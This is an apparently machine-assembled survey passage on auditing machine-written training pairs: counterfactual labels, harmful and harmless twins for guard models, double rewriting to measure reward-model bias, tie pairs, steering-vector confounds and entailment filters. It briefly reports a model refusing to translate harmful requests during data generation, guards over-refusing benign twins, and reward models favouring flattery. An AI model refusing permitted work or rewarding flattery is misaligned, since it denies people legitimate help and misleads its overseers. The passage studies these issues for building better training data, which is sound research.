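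This figure is not comparable with the 58% average for film reviews, because GPT-4o had to keep the label here, whereas the generators in the other study had to change it. An edit too small to change the label therefore counts as a success here but as a failure in the film review study.

The audit also covered only edits that had passed the checks. Suppose a model writes 100 counterfactuals and gets 60 right. A checker then accepts 57 of the correct ones and 4 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 61 that remain, 93% are correct, but a developer who used the generator without the checker would get only 60% right. The 83.1% from Chen and colleagues was also measured after filtering, so GPT-3's raw output was probably worse.

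A filtered rate also depends on how well the checker does the particular task. Ravuru and Srivastava chose Qwen3-32B after it matched the majority's label on 80.3% of 1,350 sentence pairs, drawn from a collection on which people often disagree. They treat this as a worst case, which is reasonable, but people also disagree about requests near the border of a safety policy.

### Harmful and harmless twins

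Counterfactual pairs for safety training usually match a harmful request with a harmless twin on the same topic.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model from Astroware AI, uses such twins on a large scale. Its developers first wrote a safety policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for harm. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate uses include analysing a fire investigation report.

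A generator then writes a harmful request and its harmless twin together. The twin should stay on the same topic and keep the risky vocabulary where possible, but have a legitimate purpose. The developers allow nine kinds of purpose, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic. The source data contains 155,769 harmless twins made this way.

The pipeline has several automatic checks. One tests whether the label matches the content, and another rejects or rewrites requests meant to be harmless that have drifted into practical instructions for causing harm. A judge model compares each request with the policy and rewrites any that have drifted from it. Other filters remove empty texts and refusals. Another model has to justify each label, and the system flags the request if that model can't.

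The refusal filter deals with a failure that labeling by construction would hide. The developers also had models translate the pairs into other languages, and a model sometimes refused to translate a harmful request. A filter that looked for English phrases missed one refusal in Swahili, which entered the data as a harmless request. The developers replaced that filter with one that compares meanings across languages.

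Checks can also reject valid data. In a trial with Amharic, a model meant to check that translations kept their harmful intent rejected 29 of 30, although manual review found them accurate. The developers switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives no human-checked error rate for the twins. Its smaller model averaged 90.9 out of 100 on seven public benchmarks, but a guard can score well despite some wrong labels in its training data. If 1% of the twins were actually harmful, the data would contain more than 1,500 harmful requests labelled as safe.

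A twin's correct label also depends on which developer's policy applies. When HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with public benchmarks, they judged the benchmark wrong in 51.5% of them. For example, one benchmark labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. The reviewers applied HaloGuard's own policy, so the figure partly measures how far that policy differs from the policies behind the benchmarks.

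### Why dual-use requests fail most

To build their benign, dual-use and malicious requests, Uppaal and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reduce each topic to a neutral task, then write all three versions with the same level of detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the intent of each version, and GPT-5.4 revised those with the wrong intent, one at a time. The researchers discarded any set that still failed after revision. Claude then checked that the versions in each remaining set still described the same task.

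The dual-use version is mislabeled most often, probably because it can turn out either benign or malicious. A writer can make a request more clearly benign by adding a good reason, or more clearly malicious by adding a bad one, but a dual-use request has to leave both readings open. An example is "How can I see where a phone has been this week?" Changing "a phone" to "my own phone" would make the request look benign, and adding "without her noticing" would make it look malicious. Language models tend to add this kind of context when asked for a realistic request.

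Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, checked the final data. On average, they accepted 100% of the benign and malicious requests and 97.8% of the dual-use ones. The data had already been filtered, so these rates don't measure how often the first drafts failed. The test for dual-use requests was also lenient, since a request needed only plausible benign and malicious uses. Many ordinary requests, such as one for directions to a bank, would pass.

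GPT-5.4 wrote four paraphrases of each dual-use request after the intent check, and annotators were asked about intent only for the three main versions, so neither step checked the paraphrases' intent. On average, the models tested gave safe responses to some wordings and unsafe responses to others in 25% of the sets of dual-use wordings. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to models' sensitivity to small changes in wording, but some of it could come from paraphrases that shifted a borderline request towards one intent.

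### A correct label is not yet a useful contrast

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that stores paired descriptions of what to block and what to allow. To test it, the researchers took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and had a Qwen3 model write a harmless twin for each, close to the original in topic and style. Three of the researchers independently rated 100 of these twins, judging whether each was harmful separately from whether it looked harmful.

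None of the 100 twins in the sample got a majority of harmful ratings, and 97 got none. The raters also found all 100 natural. A few percent of the remaining twins could still be mislabeled, but this result is far better than the results for film reviews.

However, the twins averaged only 1.23 on a 1-to-5 scale of how harmful they looked, and most read as ordinary requests. Even without the guard, Qwen3-8B, the model the guard protected, refused at most 1.6% of them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these twins represent everyday traffic, and they use *XSTest* and another public test to cover harmless requests that look dangerous.

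A counterfactual can have the right label but teach a model little. Suppose a developer pairs "How can I track my partner's phone without them knowing?" with "Which phone should I buy for my partner?" Both requests concern a partner's phone, and the labels "refuse" and "answer" are correct. But the second request changes the task as well as the intent, and the change of task is off-target. A guard model that reacts only to the word "track" gets both right, so the pair doesn't teach it about intent. A better counterfactual would be "How can I check whether someone is tracking my phone?", because both requests then mention tracking and the guard has to use intent to tell them apart.

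Closer twins are harder to label. Only four of the 100 twins received a harm rating of 3 or higher from any rater, and two of those were cybercrime requests that one rater thought could serve a harmful or a harmless purpose. Uppaal and colleagues had the most trouble with dual-use requests for a similar reason. A very low error rate may therefore mean that the generator is good, or that it produced few difficult cases. The twins in *HaloGuard 1.0* are meant to be difficult, but they have no published error rate.

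Shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee a strong contrast either. The instructions for each HaloGuard twin name four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or datasets to build on. If those names appear only in the harmless requests, a guard could learn that mentioning a statute makes a request safe. A developer can test for such shortcuts by training a simple classifier using only which words occur in each request. If it can separate new harmful requests from their twins, a guard could do the same without learning anything about intent.

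## Rewrites that change more than they were asked to

A counterfactual can have the right label and still differ from its original in ways nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite a film review so that it no longer began with a vowel. The original began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars". GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. A reward model scored the original at −7.6 and the rewrite at −5.6. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

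A rewrite can change the target attribute as asked but also change the length, tone, grammar or topic. A label check can't catch this error, because the label is right. One unintended change does little harm, but if the same change regularly comes with the new label, a model trained on the pairs may learn that change instead of the target attribute.

Off-target changes also tend to come in groups. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs to test whether reward models favor features such as length and jargon. In their sample pair for length, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one. But the long version also changes "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification" and adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day. A reward model that prefers it could be responding to the length, the jargon or the advice.

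### Rewriting twice

RATE is a method for measuring how strongly a reward model responds to one attribute, such as positive sentiment, when the rewrites are imperfect. The quantity it estimates is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

R is the reward model's score for a response to the prompt X. Y(1) is the response with the attribute, and Y(0) is an otherwise identical response without it. E is the average over all prompts and responses. The data contain only one version of each response, so the other has to be produced.

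The simplest approach compares the average score of positive responses with that of negative ones, without rewriting them. The result also reflects every other difference between the two groups. It is better to rewrite each response to the opposite sentiment and compare it with the original, but the rewriter's habits, such as fixing typos, then affect only one side of each comparison.

RATE puts those habits on both sides. For a positive review, it works as follows:

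1. A language model rewrites the review as negative, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. The model rewrites the result as positive, with the same instruction.
3. The score of the negative rewrite is subtracted from the score of the positive one.

For a negative review, the model writes the positive version first, but the subtraction is the same. The estimate is the average of these differences. When GPT-4o rewrote the film review a second time, the text began "It was great to see", still had no typos, and again scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0 for the opening vowel, whereas the comparison with the original gave −2.0.

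Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 for positive sentiment and 0.4 for having no typos. All the original reviews have typos, every rewrite removes them, and 80% of the originals are positive.

| Original | Score of original | Score of first rewrite | Score of second rewrite | Effect from original and first rewrite | Effect from the two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (80%) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 |
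| Negative (20%) | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 − 0 = 1.4 | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 |

Single rewrites give 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.76, which is too low. Double rewrites give 1.0, the true effect. If half the originals were positive, the errors from single rewrites would cancel, and single rewrites would also give 1.0. The single-rewrite error therefore depends on the mix of texts in the dataset, even when the reward model and rewriter stay the same.

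### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting works under two assumptions. The first is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may fix typos, for example, as long as it is equally likely to fix them when making a review negative as when making it positive. The second is that the effects on the score are additive, meaning that the score is the sum of one part that depends on the target attribute and the properties the rewriter never alters, and another that depends on the properties it may alter.

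Under these assumptions, off-target changes contribute the same amount on average to both sides of the subtraction, so their effect on the score cancels. The theorem then guarantees that the estimate is unbiased (equal to the true effect on average) and that its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. It does not establish that any particular rewriter meets the assumptions.

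The assumption about direction fails if the rewriter puts typos in its negative reviews but not in its positive ones. In the example above, positive rewrites would then score 1.4 and negative ones 0, so double rewriting would give an effect of 1.4 instead of 1.0.

Real rewriters may well behave differently when they add an attribute than when they remove one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded simple rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 for additions but only 7.97 for removals. Some of Reber and colleagues' samples also show a difference between directions. When GPT-4o made a statement about popular vegetables negative, it called them "unpopular choices". It also turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it can't do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. These negative versions are probably false. Double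 rewriting can't cancel that inaccuracy because only the negative side has it, so the measured effect of sentiment includes some effect of accuracy.

Additivity fails if the effect of an off-target property depends on the target attribute. Suppose the reward model adds the 0.4 for clean spelling only to positive reviews. For the original reviews, which all have typos, the true effect of sentiment is still 1.0. But double rewriting compares clean reviews with each other and gives 1.4, which would be correct for well-edited text but not for the developer's original data.

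The method also relies on each rewrite changing the target attribute. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people judged that only 58% of the rewritten film reviews had changed sentiment. If 40% of the first rewrites in the example kept the original sentiment, both texts in those comparisons would have the same sentiment, and the measured effect would fall from 1.0 to 0.6. Developers therefore still need to check labels before using double rewrites. Some texts also have no clear value of the attribute to change. GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size as one about folding them to be "annoyingly the same size".

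### How well double rewriting works

To test RATE on a case where they knew the answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The true effect of an opening vowel should be close to zero however many typos there are. As they added more typos, the simple comparison and the single rewrites showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the estimate from the double rewrites stayed near zero.

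They then measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be near zero. In a set of about 9,000 reviews, they raised the share of long reviews from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and lowered it from 50% to zero among negative ones. The estimate from the simple comparison changed sharply with the skew. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate did not drift. In another test, on 5,148 responses rated for helpfulness, the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant as helpfulness became more correlated with complexity, though double rewriting was steadier.

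Single rewriting can therefore be good enough when the rewriter's habits barely affect the score. The typo test is also favorable to RATE, because GPT-4o fixes nearly all typos in both directions. The test gives less reason to trust RATE for sentiment, where the direction may matter and nobody knows the true effect.

The choice of method changes conclusions about real reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. The company NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several biases in another, including a preference for long answers. RATE's estimates suggest that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared and that the new model may penalize complexity.

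Double rewriting can also reveal off-target changes in a dataset. If rewrites changed only the target attribute, rewriting twice would restore the original distribution of scores. When Reber and colleagues rewrote the sentiment of chatbot responses twice, the distribution shifted. Two rounds of rewriting for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60. However, the check can detect only changes that affect the score.

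Averaging signed differences, as RATE does, lets random errors cancel. Many tests instead count how often a model's answer changes, so random changes add to the count. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. But it also changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased a sentence. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests in a reanalysis of an earlier medical study remained significant. Tests with this control still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

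### Why the training pairs still need repair

Double rewriting corrects the average across pairs but not the individual pairs. Suppose the positive text is 50 words longer in one pair and 50 words shorter in the next. The average length difference is zero, yet neither pair isolates sentiment. A developer could train on two rewrites instead of an original and a rewrite, so that both texts share features such as clean spelling. But Reber and colleagues tested their method only for measurement, and a second rewrite can introduce new errors.

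Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to measure bias but single rewrites to reduce it. On their test pairs, reward models and language models used as judges disagreed with the majority of human raters 39.4% of the time. They then had GPT-4o add a feature such as jargon to responses that people had already rejected, and trained reward models to prefer the original chosen response. Overall disagreement fell to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague responses and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the models had not favored those two features more than people did.

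The responses in these training pairs also differ in a way that wasn't intended. GPT-4o rewrote every rejected response and none of the chosen ones, so a reward model could learn to penalize traces of GPT-4o's rewriting. The researchers mixed in ordinary preference pairs to limit such side effects.

Developers can also restrict the rewriting itself. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) sets a hard limit on how much the length can change when GPT-4 Turbo makes a prompt more or less polite. *VoirDire* (2026) prompts the model to keep every fact, number, name and claim when it shortens a review. Such rules only help with properties that someone thought to list. To find others, a developer could adapt a step from Ravuru and Srivastava, in which a language model reads batches of training texts, proposes surface patterns and writes a small program to detect each one. Running those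 programs on both texts in each pair would show which patterns correlate with the label.

### Pairs marked as ties

Instead of removing every off-target difference, a developer can add pairs that train the reward model to ignore such differences. Srivastava and colleagues do this in Crome by putting two responses under an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. Neither response answers that question, so the tie should be correct whatever the differences are, and nobody has to list them or rewrite anything. Safety data might contain exceptions, because dangerous instructions are arguably worse than a polite refusal under any question.

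RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome scored 87.84%, compared with 82.54% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds tied pairs, and 81.22% for ordinary training. On safety questions, Crome scored 87.14%, RRM 74.70% and ordinary training 77.48%. Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions in three of six setups. reWordBench repeats RewardBench's comparisons after changes that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. With the same Gemma model, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of change.

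Crome also trains on responses whose quality a model has deliberately raised or lowered, so these results can't be attributed to the ties alone. But every kind of tie the researchers tried did better than those quality changes alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse response to match the content of the better one. The researchers also tried ties between a response and its paraphrase, but warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. If it does, the tie would train the reward model to ignore a difference that matters.

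Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* why more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Their simplified mathematical model separates core features, which determine which response is better, from spurious features, which don't. Training puts weight on a spurious feature if it is more common in preferred responses or tends to occur with a core feature. Both patterns come from how the data are produced, so collecting more data doesn't remove them. The two responses in a valid tie don't differ in core features, and each counts as the winner half the time, so training on the tie can only change how the model uses spurious features.

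A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. Moya and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the ties with the largest gap in score when training time is limited. This makes validity more important and these pairs the most worth checking by hand, because a large gap can also mean that the rewrite changed the content and the pair should not be a tie.

### Preference pairs made by minimal revision

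A preference pair usually contains two separately written responses, which can differ in many ways besides quality. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025) made pairs whose responses were more alike. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo improved each answer while changing as little as possible. They used the revision as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

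They compared these pairs with three other kinds and trained Llama on each. The training methods included Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and their own APO-zero, which explicitly makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The table shows the largest change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. Word overlap is the share of tokens in a pair that appear in both responses.

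| How the pairs were made | Word overlap | Best change with DPO | Best change with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's answer | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two Llama answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| A judge picks the better of two answers by other models | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer is preferred to Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

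The top and bottom rows offer the most informative comparison. In both, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred response and Llama every rejected one, but only the revisions stayed close to the originals. The revised pairs improved the model, while the separately written pairs made it worse, which suggests that uncontrolled differences harmed the model.

The case for revisions over judged pairs is weaker. Revisions did much worse under DPO, so the result depends on the training method. The figures also come from the best of 18 model checkpoints saved during training. On a later edition of the test, the revisions' lead under APO-zero shrank to 5.95 against 5.35. The revisions were hardly minimal either, since fewer than half the tokens appeared in both responses.

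### The same fault in steering vectors

Because a steering vector is the difference between two groups' average activations, it also includes any off-target change that recurs across the contrast pairs. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the common off-target changes. A sample pair in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts being happy because it is sunny with being unhappy because it is raining. A vector made from many such pairs would represent weather as well as mood.

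Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a vector that had captured the label instead of the reasoning. They studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to every question about whether one statement follows from another, so it got the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions in the data wrong. The vector came from the difference between the questions the model got right and those it got wrong, which was also the difference between the two labels.

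Yuan and Vlachos raised accuracy on contradiction questions from zero to 100% by adding the vector only on those questions. But when they added it on entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500 questions. On three other reasoning tests, directly raising the probability of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as adding the vector. Adding the vector only at the final answer had the full effect, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had none.

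Their claim that no strength of steering fixes the contradictions without damaging the other answers conflicts with the 100% accuracy they report on the source data at several weaker strengths. The result from adding the vector only at the final answer doesn't depend on that claim. Because the questions came from templates rather than a language model's rewrites, the study shows how a confounded contrast misleads but doesn't measure how often machine-written pairs cause the problem.

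In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues created a confound on purpose. They built steering vectors for ten concepts from two datasets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They scored the steered text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. When each vector was the average for one concept minus the average over all concepts, the skewed topics cut the score from 0.565 to 0.306. These vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's own direction, where 1 would mean an identical direction.

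When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic's direction from the vectors, the score rose to 0.583, but this approach requires knowing which property is the confound. Their own method doesn't require that knowledge, because it keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data, and the similarity to the topic's direction fell to 0.071. However, it needs data on several concepts for comparison, and it could mistake a confound that occurs only with the target concept for part of that concept. If every harmful request in a dataset is about locks and every harmless one is about food, the activations alone can't show which difference the developer meant.

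## Auditing pairs with entailment models, paraphrase classifiers and similarity scores

A developer can't read 100,000 machine-written pairs, but can screen them with programs. The programs that need the least compute compare words and numbers, and they mostly catch broken output. Others compare embeddings. The most exact are entailment models, which test whether each text follows from the other and are usually needed to catch a change from "may" to "will". None of these programs can determine whether a request is harmful.

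### Rules about words and numbers

Simple rules catch obviously wrong output. If a rewrite is empty, the generator has failed. If it is identical to the original, a paraphrase pair is useless for training and a counterfactual pair is mislabeled.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rules like these in training reward models. A program makes small edits to the preferred response in a preference pair, such as removing headings, filler or flattery. The edits should leave the content alone, so the response and its edited version form a paraphrase pair, although Liu and colleagues call the edits counterfactuals. Each edit goes through the following check:

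1. Reject it if it is empty or identical to the original response.
2. Reject it if its token overlap with the original is below 0.55 for chat and safety, 0.75 for code or 0.85 for maths.
3. For maths and code, reject it if any number from the original is missing.
4. Otherwise, keep it.

One way to measure overlap is the share of the original's words that also appear in the rewrite. "This medicine will cause drowsiness" contains four of the five words in "This medicine may cause drowsiness", so it scores 0.80. "Which cleaners should never be mixed?" contains two of the six words in "Which cleaners are dangerous to mix?", so it scores 0.33. A threshold between these scores accepts the invalid pair and rejects the valid one, because the score falls when the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same.

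A minimum overlap makes more sense in DynaCF, where most edits only delete or tidy text. Mistakes also do limited damage there, because Liu and colleagues use the edits only to measure how much a reward model's preference depends on presentation. If an edit changes the gap between the two responses' scores, the pair gets less weight in training, though never less than a tenth. If no edit passes the check, the pair keeps its full weight. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the score on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 69.0 to 73.1.

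An edit that removed an important warning should change the score, and the method would then wrongly reduce the pair's weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may alter useful information, but they don't report how many.

Rules that compare numbers can miss changes in meaning. For example, "Take 2 tablets every 8 hours" and "Take 8 tablets every 2 hours" contain the same numbers and words. A literal comparison also flags equivalent quantities as different, as it did in the audit by Singh and colleagues. A better program would convert number words and units before comparing them, and would also compare what each number refers to.

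DynaCF has no rule for negation, but a developer could easily add one that counts words such as "not", "never" and "without" and flags any pair whose counts differ. This rule would catch a dropped "not" but miss a change from "allowed" to "forbidden". It would also flag the valid pair about cleaners, because "never" appears in only one of the questions. Sending flagged pairs to a stronger check is therefore better than deleting them.

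### Embedding similarity

The usual way to compare the embeddings of two texts is to treat them as vectors u and v and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

To compute the cosine, multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the results and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A pair passes if its cosine is above a threshold.

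To choose the similarity threshold, a developer can have people label a few hundred pairs as valid or invalid, score the pairs with the embedding model, and take the lowest threshold that lets through an acceptable share of the invalid ones. The developer should then test the threshold on new pairs. It applies only to that embedding model and that kind of text.

A simplified calculation shows why changing one word barely affects the similarity score. Suppose an embedding were the average of one vector per word, with all the word vectors equally long and at right angles. Replacing one of n words would give a cosine of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.80 for a five-word sentence and 0.98 for a fifty-word passage. Real embedding models account for context, so they can do better. But developers train many of them for search, where texts on the same subject should score high even if one contains a "not".

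*MATCHA* (Li, Etoglu and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly similarity scores separate correct statements from incorrect ones. Compared with a reference sentence saying that caffeine does not affect growth, "Drinking coffee does not affect your growth" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, and "Drinking coffee will stunt your growth" had 0.77. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, on two larger datasets, MultiNLI (sentence pairs labelled for entailment) and TruthfulQA (true and false answers to questions). BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, and SimCSE is another way of embedding sentences.

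| Measure | MultiNLI, correct texts | MultiNLI, incorrect texts | TruthfulQA, correct texts | TruthfulQA, incorrect texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 71.6 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| BERTScore | 84.1 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 81.3 |
| SimCSE | 76.3 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 55.8 |
| MATCHA | 64.8 | −9.8 | 62.5 | 15.9 |

Only a threshold between 0.77 and 0.81 would separate the two coffee sentences. At that threshold, the average correct text in MultiNLI would fail.

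Li and colleagues trained their own measure, MATCHA, on sets of three texts (a reference, a correct text and a contradictory one) to score the correct text much higher than the contradictory one. It separated correct from incorrect texts by a wider margin than any of 23 embedding models. On 600 pairs that people had rated for similarity, its agreement with the ratings was 0.45, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.08 for BERTScore.

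Another of their comparisons is less fair because it sets every threshold at the middle of the measure's range. For cosine similarity, the middle is 0, and no sensible developer would accept everything above 0. The comparison reports macro-F1, an average of how well a check identifies correct and incorrect texts. BERTScore got 33.3 on all six datasets, which is what a check gets if it accepts everything and half the texts are correct. MATCHA got 74.5 on MultiNLI.

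As Li and colleagues describe it, MATCHA processes each token separately and then averages the results, so word order should not affect the score. This is a weakness for auditing, because the two tablet instructions above would get a nearly perfect score.

None of these results isolates the effect of words such as "not" or "may". Most of the incorrect texts contradict the reference or have little to do with it, whereas a sentence with "will" in place of "may" does not contradict the reference and is probably harder to detect. Embedding similarity is more useful for detecting large changes in meaning, because a very low score between a text and its supposed paraphrase is good evidence that the generator changed the subject or refused the task.

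### Entailment in both directions

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment in one direction isn't enough for a paraphrase, so the test runs the model twice. It accepts texts a and b if

p(a entails b) > t and p(b entails a) > t

where t is a threshold such as 0.9. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, go further and define paraphrases this way. In their view, the meaning of a sentence consists of what follows from it and what it follows from, so two sentences are paraphrases if and only if each entails the other.

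The two results also show what went wrong. Suppose the original is "The clinic is open on weekdays until six."

| Rewrite | Original entails rewrite? | Rewrite entails original? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On weekdays, the clinic closes at six." | Yes | Yes | Same meaning |
| "The clinic is open on weekdays." | Yes | No | Dropped content |
| "The clinic is open on weekdays until six and has parking." | No | Yes | Added content |
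| "The clinic is open at weekends until six." | No | No | Changed content |

A strict reader could reject even the top row, because the rewrite doesn't say when the clinic opens.

"Content" here means what a text claims, so a rewrite can add content while using fewer words. For example, shortening "The test doesn't detect early infections" to "The test doesn't detect infections" makes the claim broader, and the entailment test correctly flags this as added content. It also flags a change from "may cause drowsiness" to "will cause drowsiness", because the new claim is stronger.

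Nighojkar and Licato used the two-way test to collect paraphrases. They paid crowd workers up to a dollar for a sentence that an NLI model accepted in both directions and that looked as different as possible from the original. The model accepted 64.6% of 5,007 attempts. Its outputs also served as the labels, and some were wrong. It accepted "Fracture a leg!" as a paraphrase of "Break a leg!", and it rejected a sentence that only added "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale". Workers could revise a sentence until the model accepted it, so the accepted pairs may have a higher error rate than the model normally does.

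Research on invented answers provides better evidence. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. If the answers fall into many groups, the model is probably making them up. They chose GPT-3.5 to judge entailment in sentence-length answers after finding that it agreed well with human raters. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced the method, checked the two-way test against 300 hand-labelled answers, using a much smaller model, DeBERTa. The test was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

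Farquhar and colleagues also show that entailment can depend on context. "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" They therefore include the question when they compare two answers. A developer who audits paraphrased responses should include the prompt for the same reason.

### Is the two-way test too strict?

*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) argues that requiring two answers to entail each other penalises harmless extra detail, and recommends cosine similarity instead. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of this problem. Their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, although either would probably have satisfied the person asking. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) uses a looser definition of paraphrasing, which requires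 only that the original text entail the new one.

These objections are reasonable for their original tasks, where an extra correct detail doesn't mean that a model is guessing. In a training pair labelled "same meaning", however, such a detail is an error that an audit should find.

The choice matters in practice because looser versions of the test are in use. For paragraph-length biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, because DeBERTa missed some real matches. This rule would accept "may" and "will" as equivalent, since "will cause drowsiness" entails "may cause drowsiness" and the two don't contradict each other. A developer who reuses such research code should check which rule it applies.

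### How reliable the entailment models are

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) compared a small NLI model with much larger language models. Each of 119 English test items had a source sentence, a good paraphrase and a bad one, and each model had to pick the bad one. Most of the errors were planted by hand and included negations, wrong numbers, antonyms and changes of tense. The NLI model's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 0.90 out of 1. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.86 over six prompts, ranging from 0.69 to 0.94.

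This test is easier than an audit, because the model knows that one of the two paraphrases is bad and only has to compare them. Gogoulou and colleagues also tested entailment in only one direction. They count a paraphrase as bad only if the source doesn't entail it, so shortening "it is cold and wet" to "it is cold" is not an error. The language models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

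NLI models can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a small model on SNLI and got 89.4% accuracy. The same kind of model still got 61.6% when given only the hypothesis, compared with about 33% for guessing. In the training data, for example, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" has the label "contradiction". A model that has learned to associate negative words with contradiction might reject the valid pair about cleaners because it contains the word "never".

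Román Jaimes then tested the model on contrast pairs. To make each pair, GPT-5-mini slightly changed the premise so that the label of the unchanged hypothesis would flip. For instance, if the new premise puts two boys on a trampoline "inside", the hypothesis "The boys are outside" becomes false. The model got both versions right in only 63.5% of pairs. Further training on such pairs raised the figure to 81.0%. GPT-5-mini also helped to check its own rewrites, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels. Even so, a developer should test an NLI model on close pairs before using it as a filter.

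A model that judges prose well may not judge code as well. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) reports that DeBERTa grouped programs inconsistently. When two pieces of code should do the same thing, running both on the same inputs tests this more directly.

### Paraphrase classifiers and their training data

A paraphrase classifier takes both texts together as input and outputs a yes-or-no label. It needs only one run per pair, but the label doesn't show whether content was added or dropped. The classifier's standard for a paraphrase depends on its training examples.

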